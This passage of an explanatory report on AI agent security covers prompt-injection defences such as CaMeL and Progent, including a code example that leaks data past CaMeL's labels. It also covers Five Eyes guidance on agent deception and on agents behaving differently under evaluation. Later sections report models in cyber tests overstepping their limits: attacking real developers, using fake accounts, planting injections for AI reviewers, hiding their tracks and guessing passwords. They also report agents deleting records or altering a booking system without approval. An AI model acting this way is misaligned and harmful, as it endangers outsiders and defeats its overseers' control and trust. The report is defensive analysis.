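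How much usefulness an agent loses therefore depends on its job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness if it follows a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. An agent that shops on unfamiliar websites would lose much more.

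### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current models. They recommend agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for building them. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still achieve |
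|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions; it can only choose from a fixed list | A badly chosen action from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | Changing the list of actions after reading outside data | Altered content, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Letting the model that reads a document use harmful tools or pass on free text | A wrong verdict on that document |
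| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the planning model | A false value in a variable |
| Code then execute | Departing from a program written before the agent reads outside data | False values, or a different branch of the program |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in the input when the model writes its answer | A misleading result from an earlier step |

CaMeL is a code-then-execute design with labels and policies added. The simplest pattern, the action selector, suits a customer service chatbot that can only look up an order or point the customer to the right settings page. This pattern is also the most limited, because developers have to foresee every useful action.

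A fixed plan offers limited protection if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose plan contains only routine commands for finding and moving files. A planted instruction could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Their advice on screening CVs applies to the recruitment agent. In a map-reduce design, a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience. The system then ranks the candidates using those answers. A hidden instruction to reject everyone who worked for a rival company can't affect the other candidates, because the model that reads it never handles their CVs.

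The injected line can still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an especially impressive CV could do the same. The company now risks giving someone an undeserved interview instead of having its applicant database stolen.

### Designs that followed CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail at the handover, even if every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a plan that sent the applicants' details to both Julie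 and the attacker.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels to communicate. One carries instructions and must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The researchers ran both designs without data policies.

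CaMeL reduced usefulness less with stronger models, presumably because they are better at writing a complete program before they have seen the data. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share for those two by less than one further point.

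Garby and colleagues tried to let agents complete some of the tasks that strict policies prevent. Their agent, Randori, can include a step in its plan that explicitly accepts a piece of untrusted data for a sensitive use. For example, it can accept the amount on a bill that the user has asked it to pay. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

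Most of these results come from fixed attacks, against which many filters and trained models had also looked safe. Two groups have since used adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised each injection up to six times, using only reports of whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences tested, though it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o mini, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent.

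Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to deceive the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded no more often, at 2.6%, though they caution that this was a single hand-written attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

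In these results, designs outside the model have held up better against adaptive attackers than filters have, but in far fewer tests. They also appear to be rare in everyday products. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security company Sophos, reports that no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern.

### False answers and faulty policies

A fixed plan limits which actions an agent takes, but an attacker can still influence the content of those actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of agent defences, explains that in dual LLM designs an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. If the sales manager asks for a summary of a supplier's offer, the supplier's email can make the summary false. CaMeL's developers didn't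 set out to prevent this.

The policies can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues note that designs that track data flow resist cleverly worded injections only if the policies are correct. If an administrator makes a shared folder readable by everyone and a colleague later saves the board minutes there, CaMeL will let the assistant send the minutes to a stranger.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the manager might paste in text from a malicious website without noticing an instruction in it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

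Another difficulty is that CaMeL's policies check one step at a time, so they may approve each of 50 small payments that together empty an account. *CaMeLoT* (2026) tries to solve this with rules about whole sequences of actions.

Information can also leak without any labelled text leaving the system. Suppose a plan sends a customer one standard reply if the quarantined model answers yes and another if it answers no. A planted instruction could tell that model to answer yes only if the company's confidential notes mention a merger. The reply contains no text from the notes, but the customer learns whether they mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels don't prevent this if they track data but not which branch the program took.

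### Approval fatigue

When a policy can't determine whether an action is safe, these designs usually have the assistant ask the user. This works for an occasional unusual payment, but less well for requests such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where outside text is supposed to cause an action. An assistant with strict policies would ask about each such request.

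Willison fears that people who receive constant requests will start saying yes to everything. He points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Attackers can exploit this habit by making a harmful action look like one the user approves every day.

Careful reading doesn't always help either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack in which the assistant hides stolen data in an email using invisible characters. The manager would see an ordinary reply to a customer and approve it. They also note that many computer commands mean little to people without technical training, and that checking an email through a voice assistant is harder than reading it.

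Good policies can reduce the number of approval requests. If the interpreter lets the assistant write to known contacts without asking, a request to approve an unfamiliar address stands out more. But someone has to write and maintain those policies, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking through them.

### When the planning model makes the mistake

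Ma and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the agent's model and that the attacker controls only the data the agent reads. Control-flow integrity depends on the same assumption. It guarantees that outside text can't change the plan, but if the planning model writes a harmful plan, the interpreter will carry it out unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

The policies depend less on the planner, because ordinary code applies them to every call. *CaMeLoT* notes that they can block some unsafe actions even when the model's plan is corrupt. Garby and colleagues proved that, in Randori, a plan that never explicitly accepts untrusted data complies with the policies even if an attacker fully controls the planning model. This holds only if the developers have labelled the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. A planner that is allowed to accept untrusted data can weaken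 this protection, and nothing in the design stops it from accepting such data too freely.

CaMeL comes with no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found a way for a hostile plan to get round its labels. A program like this one could reveal whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich")
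```

CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If the balance is high, the third line changes `tmp` and labels it secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and never gets the secret label. The program sends the email, and the attacker learns from its arrival that the balance is high. If the balance is low, the program sends no email. An attacker who controls only outside text would struggle to get such a program written, but a compromised planning model could write it directly.

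| Safeguard | If an attacker controls only outside text | If the planning model itself behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Prevents new actions | Gives no protection, since the harmful action is in the plan |
| Quarantined model without tools | Can return false answers but can't act on them | Gives no protection, since the planning model has tools |
| Policies written by people and enforced by code | Block the actions and data flows they cover | Still block them, apart from flaws such as the one above |
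| Policies a model writes or updates, as in Progent | Depend partly on whether the attacker can mislead that model | May be as bad as the plan if the same model writes both |
| Human approval | Works if the person notices the problem | Works if the person notices the problem |
| Removing the tool | Prevents the action | Prevents the action |

The recruitment agent that deleted its waiting applications falls in the right-hand column. No outside text misled it, so the deletion would have been part of its own plan, and CaMeL's separation of the two models would not have prevented it. A policy against deleting unscored applications would have, but only if someone at the company had thought to write one.

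## May 2026: the Five Eyes guidance adds misbehaviour without an attacker

On 1 May 2026 six cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which lists an agent's own misbehaviour among the security risks. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the American agencies CISA and the NSA and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes it as the first Five Eyes cyber-security guidance specifically about agents.

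Earlier documents had briefly mentioned misbehaviour without an attacker. BSI's 2023 warning noted that models can make wrong decisions without an attack, and the international guidelines of November 2023 asked developers to consider a component that "behaves unexpectedly". The 2026 guidance includes "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" in its scope, alongside threats to agents and vulnerabilities in them, and gives behaviour risks their own chapter.

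### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), keeps the same groups.

| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario | Is there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Yes, using a compromised tool |
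| Design and configuration | Developers add unvetted components, check permissions only once or fail to separate systems | A customer support agent relies on an old permission check after someone takes over its scheduling component | Yes, using the component |
| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | An update agent deletes firewall logs | Yes, an insider |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | A flaw in how agents delegate work overloads the system | Not at first |
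| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment and the result is wrong | No |

In the procurement scenario, the company reviews the agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

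The structural scenario starts with an ordinary fault in which planning, retrieval and execution agents keep passing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and invent answers, which others accept as true. One agent then chooses a tool that is "malicious or misconfigured", and the tool feeds harmful instructions back into the system. The agencies don't specify which it was, and the damage to the company could be the same either way.

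The group names therefore don't reliably show whether an attacker is involved. The scenario for behaviour risks has an attacker, but the one for accountability risks doesn't. The term "rogue agents" can also mislead, because AI safety researchers often use it for systems that escape their operators' control, with or without an attack. The agencies use it under structural risks for agents that someone has compromised, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with the model.

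### What counts as a behaviour risk

The guidance introduces behaviour risks with an odd example, the update agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to. The scenario would fit equally well under privilege risks, because the company gave the agent too much access and no way to check who was asking. The agent did not misunderstand the request or pursue an aim of its own.

The text that follows covers much more, starting with goal misalignment. The agencies' example is the agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Nobody attacks this agent, but it leaves the server open to flaws that criminals may already know how to exploit, which helps explain why a cyber-defence agency would care about specification gaming.

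The agencies describe two related failures. The first, over-optimisation, means taking a goal to an extreme because nothing enforces a limit. The same agent might keep a server connected while an intruder is using it. The second is misreading a vague instruction. A manager who tells the recruitment agent to "clear" last year's applications may want them archived, but the agent may delete them.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied this category to a case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got the bookings but had not explicitly approved how the assistant made them.

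#### Deception and changed behaviour during tests

The agencies write that agents can take actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", a description that does not require the software to have a motive. Designers optimise agents to score well on important tests, and the agents can learn to adjust their behaviour to the situation. An agent may then behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation, even if nobody is evaluating it.

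The agencies also make a stronger claim, that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which means giving false information or hiding their capabilities and intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it. The agencies cite no experiments for this and don't estimate how often it happens. A security manager could reasonably treat the claim as a reason to check an agent's reports, but couldn't use it to calculate a risk.

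If agents do behave better under evaluation, that also weakens one of the guidance's main recommendations, that companies introduce agents in phases and extend their freedom as confidence grows. A pilot is a kind of test, so an agent could gain more freedom by behaving better in the pilot than it would later. The agencies partly allow for this by telling developers to vary the timing and circumstances of evaluations, and telling companies to keep evaluating after deployment and withdraw access if an agent fails.

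#### Unforeseen abilities and deliberate attacks

Agents may also develop abilities that their designers did not program or expect. They can combine tools in unplanned sequences, so that a small error becomes a large one, and groups of agents can interact in unstable ways. These behaviours make the risks hard to assess fully before deployment. They also complicate least privilege, because a company usually approves permissions one at a time. Permission to export applicant records and permission to send email may each look reasonable, but together they let the agent send the records to anyone.

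Finally, the group includes deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks, corrupted training data and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model misclassify something). The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat because it can use its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

Combining attacks and unprompted misbehaviour suits a company that has to act before it knows the cause. If the recruitment agent starts deleting records, the company should suspend its access whether or not an instruction hidden in a CV was responsible. The cause matters more afterwards. If it was a planted instruction, the company can block the sender and search for the same text elsewhere. If it was the agent's target, any other agent with the same target may do the same thing. One of the recommended logging measures would help investigators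 identify the cause, because it records which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

### The guidance does not rank prompt injection first

The agencies describe prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from language models. Their example is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and they add that web searches can expose agents to indirect prompt injection. They do not rank the threats or call prompt injection the most persistent threat to agents, although some summaries attribute that claim to them. They come closest to setting a priority when they describe privilege risks as "a key concern".

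The agencies also do not repeat David C's December 2025 argument that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. The NCSC helped write the guidance, but its further reading list omits his post. The agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy and filters for prompt injection, and write that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. This is compatible with his argument, but a reader who saw only the guidance would not learn that the weakness could be permanent.

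### "Fundamentally IT systems"

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber-security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". These systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and connect to other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as other computer systems.

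For a security team, this means treating an agent much like another account holder. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the company should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any others. An agent should receive credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them. The company can do all this without understanding how the model reaches its decisions.

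The reasoning is strongest for attacks on agents. It explains the behaviour risks less well, because an agent's use of networks and hardware has little to do with why it would disable security updates or conceal a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) itself wrote, on the web page that introduces the guidance, that agents bring risks that "differ from those associated with traditional software". The agencies acknowledge in the guidance that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature.

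These statements are compatible if "fundamentally IT systems" is mainly a claim about who should manage the risk. The existing security team would take responsibility and add new controls where the old ones fall short. One that falls short is cryptographic attestation, which can reveal tampering by requiring an agent to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. An agent that games its target would pass because nobody has modified it.

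### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies ask organisations to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether they need an agent at all. A company might be able to simplify a repetitive process or drop it instead. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

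The agencies do not define a low-risk task, but they suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The recruitment agent would probably not qualify as low-risk, because CVs contain personal information and a wrong rejection could deny someone a job. An agent that only booked interview rooms for candidates a person had already chosen would be easier to justify. The agencies also want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself.

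This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. According to the introduction, agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and later chapters explain how to control system resets and the deletion of critical records, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would not perform. The conclusion is also less restrictive than the introduction. It tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later move on to riskier ones. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go beyond the limit and want them to have controls in place when they do.

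#### The NCSC's companion post

On 15 May 2026, the NCSC published a blog post titled *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* about the guidance. In it, the NCSC asks organisations to think ahead about agents that misunderstand a task, go beyond their scope or are manipulated, and only manipulation requires an attacker.

The post is otherwise less explicit about misalignment than the guidance. It describes unpredictable behaviour as a particular problem when an agent can interpret its goals in ways a person would not expect. But it doesn't mention deception or agents behaving differently under evaluation, which are the more unusual half of the behaviour risks in the guidance.

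The post says that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The people responsible should have the authority and an incentive to intervene. If an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, the NCSC considers the agent "not ready for deployment". Incident plans should cover failures, misuse and "loss of control", a term more common in AI safety than in advice on network security.

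### Which controls address which failures

The agencies group the guidance's well over a hundred recommendations by stage, from design to operation, and note the main audience for each stage. The table covers the recommendations most relevant to unprompted misbehaviour.

| Control | Risk it addresses | What it could miss | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and adversarial tests that reward secure behaviour as well as performance | Specification gaming | Loopholes that appear only in real use | Developers and vendors |
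| Tests under varied conditions | Behaviour that changes under evaluation | An agent that still recognises the test | Developers and vendors |
| Explicit lists of forbidden actions, with hard limits | Over-optimisation and vague goals | Harmful actions nobody listed | Vendors and operators |
| Comparing the agent's current objective with the approved one | Goal drift | A badly chosen goal that has not changed | Vendors and operators |
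| Comparing stated intentions with actions | Deception | A harmful plan that the agent states openly | Vendors and operators |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Any cause | Actions that nobody classed as high-impact | Vendors and operators |
| Rollback and reversibility | Any cause | Effects outside the company's systems | Developers and vendors |
| System-theoretic analysis | Failures that arise between components | Losses the analysts did not consider | Security practitioners and researchers |

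The recruitment agent shows why a company would need more than one of these checks. Goal-drift monitoring compares the objective the agent is pursuing with the one the company approved. Here both are to empty the queue, so the monitor detects no drift. If the agent says it will delete the waiting applications and then deletes them, its stated intentions match its actions, so a check comparing the two would also miss the problem. If it describes the deletion as tidying up old records, the description may still be close enough to pass that check.

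Requiring human approval would have stopped the deletion, and a backup would have reversed it. Both safeguards work regardless of what caused the agent's decision. The agencies name the deletion of critical records as an action that should wait for a person's approval. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that treats deleting an application as harmless may not ask first.

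Reversibility only goes so far. The company can restore its records, but it can't take back a rejection that a candidate has already read.

Several of the measures against deception do not rely on the agent's own account. Independent monitoring systems compare the agent's reports with system logs that it has no permission to write to. Requests to delete logs go into quarantine until a person reviews them, which would also have stopped the insider in the update scenario.

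The agencies also suggest that agents check each other's work. Moderately risky actions would need several agents to agree, and high-stakes actions would need a person's approval as well. If the agents all run on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may make the same mistake.

#### Analysing the whole system

Security analysts often examine components one at a time, but the agencies consider this insufficient for agents, whose risks often arise from interactions between parts. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the recruitment agent, an analysis would run roughly like this:

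1. The analysts list the losses the company wants to avoid, such as losing an application before anyone has assessed it.
2. They map who or what controls each part of the system. The manager sets the target, the agent calls the tools and the database enforces permissions.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or to continue it for too long. Deleting an application is dangerous if nobody has scored it.
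4. They look for everything that could lead to that action. A line hidden in a CV could, and so could a colleague's request or the target of an empty queue.
5. They add a constraint, for example that the database rejects any request to delete an unscored application.

Analysts using this method start with the loss and then look for its causes, so they can find an attack and a badly chosen target in the same exercise. A list of attackers' techniques would lead them to the hidden text but probably not to the target. The agencies also recommend a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which works backwards from a past incident. They propose using both methods to address safety and security together.

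STPA is a marginal part of the guidance, however. It appears in a final chapter about future risks, addressed to practitioners and researchers, and the agencies give no worked example. A small company is unlikely to attempt it without help.

#### What the agencies leave to developers

Developers and vendors are mainly responsible for the controls that would change an agent's tendencies rather than its permissions. The agencies recommend that they test for specification gaming, train agents in simulated environments where mistakes do no real harm, and use interpretability tools, which help people examine how a model reaches its decisions. The agencies suggest that operators consult these recommendations when choosing a product.

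An operator has few ways to check whether a supplier has followed them. It can ask for test results, but the agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The category of "developers" also combines companies that train models with companies that build agents on them. A firm that rents access to another company's model may be able to change its instructions and tools, but often can't retrain it. Such a firm must rely on the model's developer for some of the most important measures against misalignment, and can protect itself mainly by restricting what the agent can do.

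### What other agencies advise

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI had already addressed some of the same problems in a joint paper on zero trust, a security approach in which a system checks every request and trusts no component automatically. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) dates the paper to August 2025, though it wrongly names the data protection authority CNIL as the French author. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a summary of the paper, lists measures that would also restrain a misaligned agent, including limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. The summary does not identify unprompted misbehaviour as a separate risk.

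BSI has written in more detail about attacks, in a guide to evasion attacks such as indirect prompt injection. The Decoder quotes BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution" and reports that agents are especially at risk. A BSI spokesperson said the agency was also preparing security criteria for agents, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.

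In the US, NIST covers attacks in its taxonomy and wider harms in its risk management framework, while the Five Eyes agencies cover both in one chapter.

The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, published a paper two months after the Five Eyes guidance. ENISA (2026) concentrates on attackers who use AI to find software flaws and combine them into working attacks. It also describes agents on computers and in browsers as "critical new attack surfaces". It does not discuss agents that misbehave unprompted. However, ENISA wants developers to train models to be "structurally constrained", which it calls stronger than a guardrail. That could cover misalignment, but ENISA does not explain what the constraint would be or how training would create it.

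ENISA also differs from the Five Eyes agencies on human approval. Both want people to oversee AI, and ENISA recommends human review in incident response. But ENISA warns that the committees that approve changes to company systems may be too slow when an attack takes only minutes. Providers of critical services may therefore have to let software install security patches without waiting for human approval. ENISA expects organisations to weigh the risk that an automatic update could break a system against the near-certainty of an AI-driven breach.

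## July to October 2026: AI agents attack outsiders during tests

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 warned that agents could deceive people and do damage without an attacker. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had each disclosed that models under test had attacked people or organisations on the real internet. The testers had asked the models only to solve security exercises. AISI and Anthropic then spent months investigating why the models had done this and what their records could show about it.

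### AISI's exercise

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can practise hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, each model had to work through many steps on its own to find a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

The testers gave the models internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI wanted to measure the most a model could do, and both choices were standard in its cyber tests at the time.

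On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour and then searched the records. It found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, all from the previous few days.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
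| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about a fifth of its runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

### The attack on a software project

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts a piece of software in order to reach whoever installs it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describe the sequence, drawing on Anthropic's later analysis:

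1. Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes to the flag and failed. It noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where developers share code, and looked for a project from which that machine might be downloading software. The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.
2. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code.
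3. An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to vouch for the code and to press the project's maintainer to accept it.
4. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to put the malicious code back.

The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run ended only when the agent ran out of tokens. UK AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

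Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, so the records provided a concrete example of what the Five Eyes agencies had warned about.

### A model that writes prompt injections

The agent also planted prompt injections to try to get its malicious code run. It placed instructions where other automated AI systems might read them, and sent messages meant to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. Anthropic examined eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of the test. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to add text to steer the reviewer.

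To the project's maintainer, this would have been an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and limits on what a coding assistant may do would help equally whether a criminal or a model had written the text. But for AISI it was a case of misalignment, because no person had decided to attack the maintainer. Whether an incident involves an attacker can therefore depend on whose system the investigators are examining.

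One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. AISI had set these runs up separately, but the runs could still influence each other through the open internet.

### Why AISI thinks it happened

UK AISI gives several causes. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. Errors in some of the instructions made it harder by ruling out the intended route to the flag. AISI had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

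The faulty instructions can't fully explain the attacks, because some agents attacked outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. In seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 also tried to attack the route those instructions had ruled out. It looked for any way to the flag, which resembles the specification gaming described in the Five Eyes guidance.

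AISI had isolated the test machines from its own systems but left them connected to the internet. The agents used that connection, so this was not a sandbox escape, despite some press reports. AISI also reported in August that no agent had attacked its systems. Anthropic later found that in six of the eight other runs, Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This was at least an attempt to gain more access than the testers had given it, even if AISI would not count it as an attempted escape.

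AISI cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions, and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It had no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. However, one of those conditions, the absence of classifiers, also exists outside tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers in its general-release model, Fable 5.

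The August report did not settle how far the agent believed its surroundings were fictional. During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If it had good reason to think they were invented, the test would be mainly at fault.

### What changed when the target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident with different evidence. On long tasks, an agent's software regularly replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so the model's input doesn't grow too long. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and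 that the internet was real.

They used each summary in two ways. In one, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still kept attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in only 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced the attacks, while information about the target had no effect on them, which supports AISI's view that the missing instruction mattered. Three failures in 25 would still be a poor record for a safeguard, although developers would normally put a prohibition in the system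 prompt rather than in a summary.

Five other models also frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would cause harm: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

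These replays probably exaggerate how readily the other models would start an attack. Each model took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already prepared, and the researchers counted further preparation as continuing the attack. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays, but it never delivered malicious code in a separate set of scenarios where it had to start the attack itself.

### Bad reasons for calling people simulated

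When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that he was part of the exercise and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues judged 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared.

| Reason given by Mythos 5 | Share of its answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for the Claude coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use the assistant |
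| Records in the test network show look-ups of GitHub and the maintainer's email provider | 86% | Many people use these services, and nothing links the look-ups to him |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real profiles do |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had searched for projects that matched the theme |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger | 17% | This assumes that the exercise authorised the attack |
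| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that lets the model finish its task shapes how it reads the evidence. They argue that a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models. They also point out that every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

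The second ground is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so most arguments for that conclusion would have been sound and would not have made the list. The comparison between models is better evidence, and so is the model's willingness to attack after answering that the target was real. A mistaken belief that the target was fake couldn't explain that willingness, unless the model answered questions on a different basis from the one it acted on.

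The researchers consider a version of that last possibility, in which alignment training taught Mythos 5 to answer direct questions well but did not have the same effect on its behaviour during long, difficult tasks. They could not test this, because they had no detailed information about the training.

Mythos 5 and the other models also often attacked without writing anything about harm. Depending on the model, reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs where the model continued the attack.

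### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. In September it published an alignment assessment based mainly on the first three.

In all four cases, an outside partner had built a capture-the-flag exercise for Anthropic and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As at AISI, the cyber safeguards were off.

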